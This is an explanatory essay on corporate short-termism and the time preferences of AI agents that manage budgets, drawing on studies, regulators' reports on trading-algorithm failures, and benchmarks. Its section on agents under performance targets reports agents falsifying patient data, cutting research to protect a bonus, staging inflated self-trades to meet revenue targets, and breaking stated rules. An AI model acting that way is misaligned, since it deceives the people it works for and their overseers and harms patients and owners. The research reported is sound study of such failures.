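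Impatient shareholders may still want a company to make long-term investments, because they can sell their shares at a higher price once buyers expect the later profits. Jensen cited evidence that share prices rise when companies announce new investments. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* identifies ways this can fail. For example, trading unrelated to a company's prospects makes prices more volatile and can raise the cost of capital.

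Stein argued, against Jensen, that a rise in the share price when a company announces a project doesn't show that its managers invest enough. If they approve only projects that return more than 21.6%, any project they announce must be very good, so the price will rise more. He was also cautious about start-ups, because a young biotechnology company's current earnings reveal little about its future, so its managers gain much less by inflating them than managers of a mature company do.

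Short-term targets may even benefit owners, because managers left alone may spend on pet projects and a profit target limits this. In Terry's estimated model, short-term pressure raises a company's value by about 1% because it disciplines managers. It also reduces research, and research benefits other companies and their customers as well as the company that pays for it. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?* (2023), short-term pressure lowers annual economic growth by 0.05 percentage points and social welfare by about 1%.

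A growth effect that small wouldn't show up in the national figures that Kaplan and Roe use, so they and Terry could all be right. Kaplan and Roe's evidence counts against the claim that short-termism has crippled the economy, but an agent at one plant needs to know whether its managers' refusals reflect what the owners want. The vesting dates and the bunching of profits just above forecasts are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that decisions made close to a target often don't reflect what the owners want.

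Terry's result also means that the answer depends on whom the agent serves. A profit target that restrains managers may be worth keeping if the agent serves the owners, but the lost research counts against the target if the agent serves the public.

### Reporting every three months or every six

In September 2025 President Trump called for American companies to report earnings every six months instead of every three, an idea he had raised in 2018. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which sets the reporting rules, supported a change. Supporters expect managers to plan further ahead with fewer deadlines. Opponents reply that investors would wait longer for bad news and that insiders would have more time to trade on it.

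Evidence is mixed on whether more frequent reporting reduces companies' investment. American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam compared companies that had switched with companies that hadn't yet, and found that investment fell substantially after the switch. Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found no clear effect on investment from either change. Fewer than 10% of the British companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015.

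The British experience seems closer to what would happen in the United States now, because companies would probably keep reporting quarterly if their investors expected it. The American study covers a larger change, but in a period when analysts' forecasts mattered less.

The reporting rule matters less to an agent's decisions than its own target does. If the plant agent is still required to maximize quarterly profit, a switch to half-yearly reports does not change what it does. If its target also became half-yearly, it would postpone the ten-year repair 19 times instead of 39.

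### Agents under performance targets

Tests of language models give reasons to doubt that an agent will ignore the pressures that distort managers' decisions, even though it has no shares to sell and no career to protect.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 simulated jobs where the honest result fell short of a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, over the limit of 10. One model decided these results were probably data errors and overwrote them.

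In the 2026 revision of the benchmark, which covers twelve models, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs. Newer versions had a lower rate than older ones in five model families and a higher rate in four. Other language models scored the runs, without human checks. The benchmark also measures willingness to break rules, which is different from impatience. An agent could be willing or unwilling to falsify records at a discount rate of either 1% or 30%.

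*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) examines something much closer to managerial short-termism. The researchers asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on research, marketing or equipment. A document in the files mentioned that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million that year. The forecast was just above that figure in some trials and just below it in others. The models reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, with instructions to be objective and to consider long-term value.

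When the forecast fell just short, models answering to the chief executive cut research and marketing by an extra 8.1% of the budget, or about $6,000 out of $75,000. The extra cut was 3.5% for models answering to the board and 4.3% for those answering to the auditor. The models made no such extra cuts to equipment purchases, which did not affect that year's operating income. As in the 2005 survey of executives, the same investment became less attractive when it threatened a target.

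The additional effect of answering to the chief executive is small and somewhat uncertain. The difference from answering to the auditor alone could plausibly be chance, though the difference from the board and auditor combined is clearer. A follow-up gives better support, because the extra cut was 12.2% when the bonus belonged to the models' own supervisor and 4.2% when it belonged to another executive. The models also varied widely, with five showing a significant effect and three not. All eight are well behind today's best models.

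Telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence them reduced the extra cut from 9.7% to 1.9%, while asking them to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference. So it would probably be better to tell the plant agent to disregard the manager's quarterly bonus than to ask it for a balanced view.

Ordinary business language can also make an agent less likely to consult the board. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on reports containing ambiguous safety warnings, such as a rising number of workplace incidents. The models recommended telling the board in 74% of cases when given no objective, but in only 61% when told to maximize profitability, even though the same instruction warned them not to overlook serious risks. An organization that relies on its agent to refer long-term decisions to the board should expect a profit target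 to reduce those referrals.

Newer models can inflate earnings much as a dishonest manager would. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee market in which agents run competing firms. The researchers told the agents running two roasters that they would be replaced if they missed a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, and that nothing else counted. When GPT-6 Astra controlled both roasters, they sold each other the same quantity of coffee at about 60 times the market price in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused such a deal every time.

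With a profit target instead, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. One of them then turned away real orders from shops, because filling them would have used up the overpriced stock and recorded its cost. Like Stein's managers, it gave up business to protect a reported number. Adding either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud to the prompt ended the inflated trades. The pressure was extreme and each version had only three runs, so the results show that such agents can do this but don't establish how often they would in a real company.

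Where a company writes its rules also affects whether an agent follows them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32% of runs, and pressure to finish the job raised this to 44%. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, the models broke it in 8.5% of runs even under pressure. In nearly all the violations of document rules, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. A board that records its ten-year plan only in its minutes should not count on an agent to follow it under pressure.

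### Telling inherited short-termism from poor planning

An agent may get poor long-term results because it plans badly, not because it is impatient. Even in the 50-day version of *CEO-Bench*, the simulated-company test, every model ended with less cash than it started with. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models managed a company's finances, and the company survived to the end in only 16% of their attempts. Two experienced finance professionals did far better in the same simulation. A useful test of time preference therefore needs tasks that the agent can do well when nothing is delayed.

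The test also needs a company whose true discount rate the researchers know. They could write the records of a fictional firm whose owners discount at 5% and whose managers refuse good projects whenever a quarter is tight. An agent would read these records, then decide on new projects. If it refused a repair that returns 7.2%, it would have inherited the managers' short-termism. If it approved the repair, or replied that the records could not settle the rate and asked the board, it would have corrected for it. In their experiment, So and Imas gave the models no such history and did not compare them with human managers. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to a bonus, but not whether they respond more than people would.

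Giving the same files to finance managers would provide that comparison. It might also reveal a subtler problem, in which an agent copies the average of past decisions without accounting for what drove them. Suppose managers approve 80% of good projects in comfortable quarters and 59% in tight ones, and the two kinds of quarter are equally common. An agent that imitated them but ignored the quarter would approve about 70% all year. It would be less short-sighted than the managers in tight quarters and more short-sighted in comfortable ones, when the managers had no reason to refuse good projects.

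Companies could provide evidence as they hand budgets over to agents. If agents correct short-termism, fewer companies should report profits just above forecasts after the change, and research spending should stop slowing when profits are near a target. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that patient companies may adopt agents at different times than impatient ones. They would also need to know what each agent was told to maximize, because an agent with a quarterly profit target would cut research near the end of a quarter even if it had learned nothing from previous managers.

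## What trading-algorithm failures show about objectives that leave out later effects

AI agents have not managed company budgets for long, but financial firms have used software to trade for decades. When this software fails badly, regulators often investigate and publish what went wrong, sometimes second by second. Most of the harm described in their reports was not caused by programs ignoring later effects. In the three cases below, the programs followed fixed rules and the main problems were poor checking and speed, so a different discount rate would not have prevented the failures.

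### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, the American mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Selling E-minis protects shareholders against a fall in the market, and the market had already been falling that day.

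Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. Their staffs released joint findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote much of the report in *The Flash Crash* (2017). According to the report, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

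High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms' computers trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders did not want to keep their contracts, so they soon began selling too, often to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their holdings.

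Every resale counted as volume, so the program sold faster as traders passed its own contracts around. Suppose other people trade B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, including the original sale. Volume then settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09m)

If B is 10,000, the program's sales grow as follows:

| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
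|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

If each contract changes hands 12 times, volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it finishes the order. These figures are only illustrative. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in a 2014 version of their paper that volume per minute during the actual crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Other people's panic accounts for some of that increase.

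By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen by about 5%. Offers to buy had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been. The program sold its remaining contracts while prices were recovering.

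Some individual shares fell further. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another study titled *The Flash Crash*, cite the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

### The same sale over five hours

Waddell & Reed had sold this many contracts the previous year without causing a crash. According to the joint report, it made that sale partly by hand and partly with algorithms that factored in price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6. The two sales aren't fully comparable, because traders were much more nervous on May 6 and there were fewer buyers.

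Someone with a large position to sell has to balance two risks. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves more time for the price to fall for other reasons. The program used on May 6 accounted for neither risk. Its objective also left out the effect of each minute's sales on the next minute's price and volume.

But these later effects came within minutes, and no plausible time preference could justify ignoring them. At a discount rate of 12% a year, a delay of 20 minutes reduces the present value of $4.1 billion by about $18,000. Selling at an average price 1% lower costs $41 million. Even very impatient owners would have wanted the program to consider its effect on the price. The program also had no discount rate to lower, because it followed a pacing rule and never compared the value of different plans.

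### Who or what caused the crash

The CME objected to the regulators' emphasis on this one order. In its response, quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said the order was a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. It also pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

Those percentages make the order look smaller than it was, because volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it. It is more useful to compare the order with the number of contracts other traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behavior and found that high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers held at most 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their positions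 sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors building theirs bought. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders absorbed most of the difference.

The study also found that the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. The relationship between their holdings and prices, measured second by second, was the same as on the three previous days. But shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. The 2014 version concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants. Both findings can be true, since trading behaviour that does little harm in a calm market can do much more when buyers are scarce. The published version is more cautious about causes because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

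The CFTC (2015) later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the conditions behind the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. The following year Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement in which he admitted the agency's allegations.

Sarao's guilty plea shows that he broke the law, but not how much he affected prices that afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues examined every E-mini order within ten price levels of the market and found that imbalances among orders far from the current price, like his, had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and their data fitted the regulators' explanation. But they could not rule out that some trading programs were reacting to such orders.

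In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found signs that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller of E-minis to buyers in other markets. When they stop, Menkveld (2017) explains, "a large seller only meets local buyers". This would help explain why an order of this size did so much damage.

The best-supported explanation is still a very large sale carried out quickly when few people wanted to buy. But nobody can rerun the day without the sale, so researchers can't measure how much each factor contributed.

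### Knight Capital's missed server

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked his work. The missed server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code used the same on-switch as the old function.

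When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started the old function, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders were complete. From 212 small customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started the old function on those servers too.

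Knight had also received a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but did not look broadly at whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The failure at Knight had nothing to do with how patient its owners were. SMARS was supposed to fill customers' orders, which was the right objective, and it would have sent the same unwanted orders whether the owners discounted the future at 1% or 30%.

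### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. He or she typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the order through the bank's controls:

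| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Warning screen | It listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode all those that could be overridden |
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | They stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | It showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" |
| Further automatic checks | They stopped about $7 billion, leaving $189 billion for the selling algorithm |
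| Controls during selling | They suspended orders worth $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader after 14 minutes | By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares |

An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes after selling began. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA (2024) points out that the bank had no hard block to reject the whole order because of its size. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

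The selling algorithm itself worked properly. It was designed to spread sales over the rest of the day, and this slow pace helped limit the loss. If it had tried to sell everything at once, cancelling 14 minutes later would have achieved little.

People were the weakest control at both companies. At Citigroup, the desk responsible for monitoring the algorithm that morning received 284 alerts and did not escalate them. Another team e-mailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. An organization that relies on an agent's warnings should expect its staff to miss some, especially if the agent sends hundreds.

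### Three faults and their remedies

These cases involve three different faults, which need different remedies:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The objective ignores later effects | The 2010 program sold without regard to its effect on the price | Include the effect in the objective, or set a price limit |
| The objective is reasonable, but the program acts too fast for anyone to correct it | High-frequency traders reduced their holdings within seconds in 2010 | Slow the program down or pause it |
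| Someone makes a plain error | Knight missed a server, and a Citigroup trader used the wrong field | Test the system, check the work and block orders that are too large |

Prices recovered after the five-second trading pause in 2010, although nobody rewrote a program's objective during it. This is some evidence that speed was a large part of the problem. Aldrich and colleagues offer another possible explanation. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market late, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling them as delayed. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, though the researchers call this idea preliminary.

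Speed also makes simple errors more expensive. If SMARS had sent one unwanted order a minute, Knight would have had 45 to deal with instead of millions.

### Controls that followed

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted its market access rule. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, or orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply.

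The rule was already in force when Knight failed. In 2011 Knight's compliance staff had listed the company's controls and judged them good enough, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined the company $12 million, in its first enforcement of the rule.

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million under its own requirements for the 2022 order, and the PRA, which regulates banks' financial soundness, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

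Exchanges have circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large price move. The SEC and the brokerage industry's own regulator began a trial of new ones in June 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. American exchanges now also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, except near the end of the day.

All these controls limit damage without requiring a choice of time preference. A patient pension fund and an impatient hedge fund can use the same kill switch and the same cap on orders. But stopping a program can also be risky. If Waddell & Reed had halted its sale halfway, its portfolio would have had less protection against a further fall. Someone has to decide in advance when stopping is worth that risk. Knight had given its staff no such guidance, and they looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

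### Slower business decisions

A program that doesn't account for its own effects can cause problems even when it acts slowly. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, which gave the sellers plenty of time to notice, but the price reached $23.7 million before someone corrected it. A maximum price would have prevented this. An agent that reacts to any figure its own actions can change, such as market prices or recent demand, therefore needs a limit that does not depend on that figure.

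Agents can also make normally slow decisions very quickly. If the plant agent may sign supply contracts of up to 200,000 each, it could sign 300 of them in a minute and commit the company to 60 million. Citigroup similarly had a $2 billion limit on each order in the basket but no hard limit on the basket as a whole. An organization should therefore cap an agent's total commitments as well as the size of each one.

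Outside trading, making an agent wait usually costs little. At an annual discount rate of 5%, delaying a payoff of 1 million by one day costs about 130. A company could hold every large contract for a day so a person can check it, though this would be impractical for a firm that trades in milliseconds.

But none of these controls would get the ten-year repair done. They react to orders that are too large, too frequent or obviously mistaken, and an agent that skips a repair to meet its quarterly target places no order. Skipping the repair also makes profit look slightly better than usual, which doesn't set off an alarm. Giving the agent an extra day or adding a kill switch would not change its decision, because its objective gives no weight to the loss in year ten.

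## What time preferences language models show when nobody sets one

If nobody gives the plant agent a quarterly target, a discount rate or a limit on how far ahead it plans, its decision about the repair depends on the time preference it acquired in training. Researchers have tried to measure this preference in language models, mostly by asking them to choose between sums of money and more recently by having them run simulated businesses.

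### A smaller reward now or a larger one later

The standard test comes from psychology. Someone chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The researcher varies the amounts and delays to find the point where the choice switches. People's answers usually fit a hyperbolic curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the later amount, D is the delay in days, and V is what the later amount is worth to the person today. A higher k means more impatience. V falls steeply at first and then flattens as the delay grows, so a person's preference can reverse when both payments are postponed equally. With k at 0.013, a person prefers $100 today to $120 in thirty days, but prefers $120 in thirteen months to $100 in a year.

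Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a 27-question version of this test to four models. Two were small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the others were a Claude and a Gemini model. The researchers compared them with published results for people:

| | k | Value today of $100 due in 30 days | Value today of $100 due in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 | $10 |
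| Human comparison group | 0.013 | $72 | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 | $52 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 | $63 |

The researchers' summary is that the models discount three to eight times less steeply than people. (The lower end comes from Qwen3-4B playing the part of a heroin user. Without the role, the gap is five to eight times.)

That makes the models patient compared with people answering questionnaires, but not compared with a business. At a k of 0.0016, $100 today is worth as much as $158 in a year, so a company with a hurdle rate of 12% is far more patient. The questions are mostly about weeks and months, so extrapolating the curve to a year or more is risky. If the curve did hold over ten years, even the most patient of these models would value the plant's 2 million loss at about 290,000 and decline the repair.

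The patience also disappeared in a closer test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept each question's immediate reward and delay but varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the two Qwen models changed their answer. Qwen3-4B now had a median k of 0.018, making it less patient than the human comparison group. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions.

Asking the models to reason first still produced choices that a single k describes poorly. Qwen3-4B then had a switching point on 10 questions instead of 26, because it mostly took the money now. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and had cited inflation as a reason at a lower offer in the same series. In another case it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, then chose to wait when the offer rose to $925, with almost the same written reasoning both times. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, agreed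 to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had at once, because waiting might help with impulse control.

### An investment that pays out after the deadline

In a larger experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked each of 30 models 960 questions about an investment. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most questions stated a date by which the results would count, from one month to fifty years away. The researchers also varied the order of the options, their labels and the surrounding story.

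The deadlines of one, two and five years have a right answer, because only the $20,000 arrives in time. A model that picks the ten-year payout there isn't being patient. It has failed to connect the deadline with the delay. Four models show the range of results:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payout | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
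| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None stated | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small model, almost always picked whichever option came first. It looks undecided in the first three rows, but it was hardly ever undecided about a particular question. When the researchers swapped the order of the options at the two-year deadline, its answer changed every time. The size of the payout made almost no difference.

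The leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, gave the right answer in 95% to 100% of cases. The researchers suspect that the Claude models used a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early money", instead of working out which option could pay out in time. This is hard to confirm from these questions because the crude rule and the correct one give the same answers up to ten years. The better evidence is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose based on the order of the options at twenty and fifty years, when both options would pay out in time.

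Only the last row concerns an unset time preference. Most of these models preferred to wait ten years, but the questions offered a very good return for waiting, so this doesn't show that their discount rates are low. Growing from $20,000 to $100,000 over the extra nine and a half years takes about 18% a year, and growing to $500,000 takes about 40%. An agent with a discount rate of 3% and one with a rate of 12% would both wait, yet they would disagree about the plant repair. GPT-5.4 responded to the amounts, choosing to wait 62.5% of the time for $100,000 and always for the larger sums.

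For some models, even the last row would be meaningless because their choices depend on the order of the options. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payout 94% of the time when the early option came first and 17% when it came second, for an overall rate of 55%.

### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Four different methods pointed to layers 17 to 35 of the stack of layers through which the model processes text. In those layers, the model's internal activity arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Just before the model answered, that ordering collapsed into a choice between "short" and "long", so the model held much finer information about time than its answers used.

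To change the preference, the researchers first trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term text by the model's internal activity. It was 99% accurate at layer 26. The classifier gives a direction from "short-term" to "long-term", and the researchers added a multiple of that direction to the activity while the model was running. The best setting, in layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, enough to turn an even chance into 77%. A negative multiple made the model's open-ended writing focus more on urgent problems. A multiple slightly larger than the best setting made its writing worse.

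The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because they studied one small model in depth and their preference questions were about money. The same layers also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so a push there may change other things. The method would also be hard to use in practice, because the strength of the push is not a discount rate and nobody could tell which strength corresponds to a board's 5%. A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't access the model's internal activity.

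### Yearly rates in larger models

The best measurements of ordinary yearly discount rates come from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026). The researchers asked sixteen models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the yearly rate that best matched each model's answers.

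The models' discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The repair is worth making at any rate below about 7.2%. If the models discounted millions of dollars over ten years at the same rates as $100 over shorter periods, twelve of the sixteen would make the repair. Fish and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the same rates would apply.

They also scored each model on how closely its answers fit any single rate, and on how often it chose correctly when the question stated the rate to use. All fifteen models that took this second test were right at least 94% of the time, and several made almost no mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro Preview could apply a rate of 5% when told to, so arithmetic errors don't explain its own higher rate of 11.3%.

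The rates also depended on the delay, more in some models than in others:

| Model | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | All delays together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-4o's high rate for one month fits an earlier result. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. A hyperbolic discount curve matched GPT-4o's answers closely, but an exponential curve did not. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, although the researchers left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

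Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future, since a hyperbola flattens out. A hyperbola also implies present bias. But Fish and colleagues suggest that a high rate over one month may instead reflect the nuisance of having to remember the money and make sure it arrives. Suppose someone discounts at 5% a year and counts the nuisance as $1. On a $100 choice, they will seem to discount at 18% a year over one month and 5.2% over five years, even though they have no present bias. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month for roughly this reason, and because the money might never come. On a repair costing 1 million, a nuisance worth a dollar would make almost no difference.

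By this measure, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus discount the future at a nearly constant rate, which would keep their plans consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested smaller models, varying the delay and the extra payment for waiting. It reports that most of them, including some that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the payment rose or the delay shrank, so there is little point in estimating a discount rate for those models.

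### How far a prompt can move it

The obvious remedy for a model's unsuitable time preference is to ask the model for a different one. Mazyaki and colleagues tried this with twelve models in 2025, telling them to be "future-oriented" in one condition and "present-oriented" in another. They gave each model a list of eight choices between a few cents sooner and a few cents later, and asked for the first one at which it would wait. The answer implied a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the two conditions could differ by at most 0.33.

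Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which are built for step-by-step reasoning, came near that maximum. GPT-4o discounted more heavily, not less, when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and the smallest Llama model's answers were scattered even when the prompt stayed the same.

The two responsive models also waited longer when they played a finance minister and less in an imagined disaster. But no model's choices changed with the user's location, and none adapted well to different kinds of people. This would be a serious weakness in an agent that had to infer its principals' time preferences from who they are. For example, it could not be trusted to guess which partner in a family firm needs cash this year.

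The stakes in that study were tiny and the models are now old, so the details may not carry over. Newer models do respond to location, at least when valuing a person's time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to decide for a user whether to accept money for waiting an extra hour at an appointment. The study changed only the user's country, across 193 countries, and found the lowest payment each model would accept. This is the price of an hour's inconvenience, not a discount rate, but an agent could easily use it to make similar trades on someone's behalf.

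On average, GLM-5.2 accepted about $1.10 for users in Africa and $6.30 for users in Europe. The averages for Claude Haiku 4.5 were $13 and $21. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, average income in the user's country accounted for more than 80% of the variation. Nobody had told the models to vary the amount this way. Doing so may seem reasonable, since an hour off work costs more where wages are higher, or unfair, since users had not asked to have their time priced by nationality.

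Rewording the question sometimes changed a model's answer more than changing the country did. Under two phrasings, Mistral Large 3's average answer ranged from $9 to $18 depending on the continent. Under a third phrasing with the same meaning, its answer was $25, the highest amount on offer, for all 193 countries. When Fish and colleagues added users' names to their question, the 36 names they tried made no significant difference to the rates, and the choice of model accounted for 98% of the variation. Adding a name is a much smaller change than rewriting the question, so the two results are compatible.

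An adjective such as "future-oriented" is also a poor instruction, even for a model that follows it, because it doesn't specify a rate. DeepSeek-Reasoner went nearly to the end of the scale, but a board that discounts at 5% wants the model to use that rate. When Fish and colleagues told models to use a particular rate, the models did so accurately.

### Simulated vending machines

All of this evidence concerns stated choices, and a model might answer questions about money sensibly but still run a business badly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model began with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and keep the machine filled. Its score was the value of its cash and stock at the end.

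Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But in one run it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, could not stock the machine, and wrongly treated ten days without sales as proof that the business had failed. It announced that it was closing, and when the $2 daily charges continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

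The record of the agent's actions suggests that it gave up months of sales after about 18 days because it misread a delivery date and misremembered a rule, though someone who saw only the accounts might call the decision short-sighted. Other models forgot orders or spent long periods doing nothing. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the models' working memory filled up. Even in the most profitable run, the agent kept ordering stock when it already had plenty in storage, a mistake in the opposite direction from impatience.

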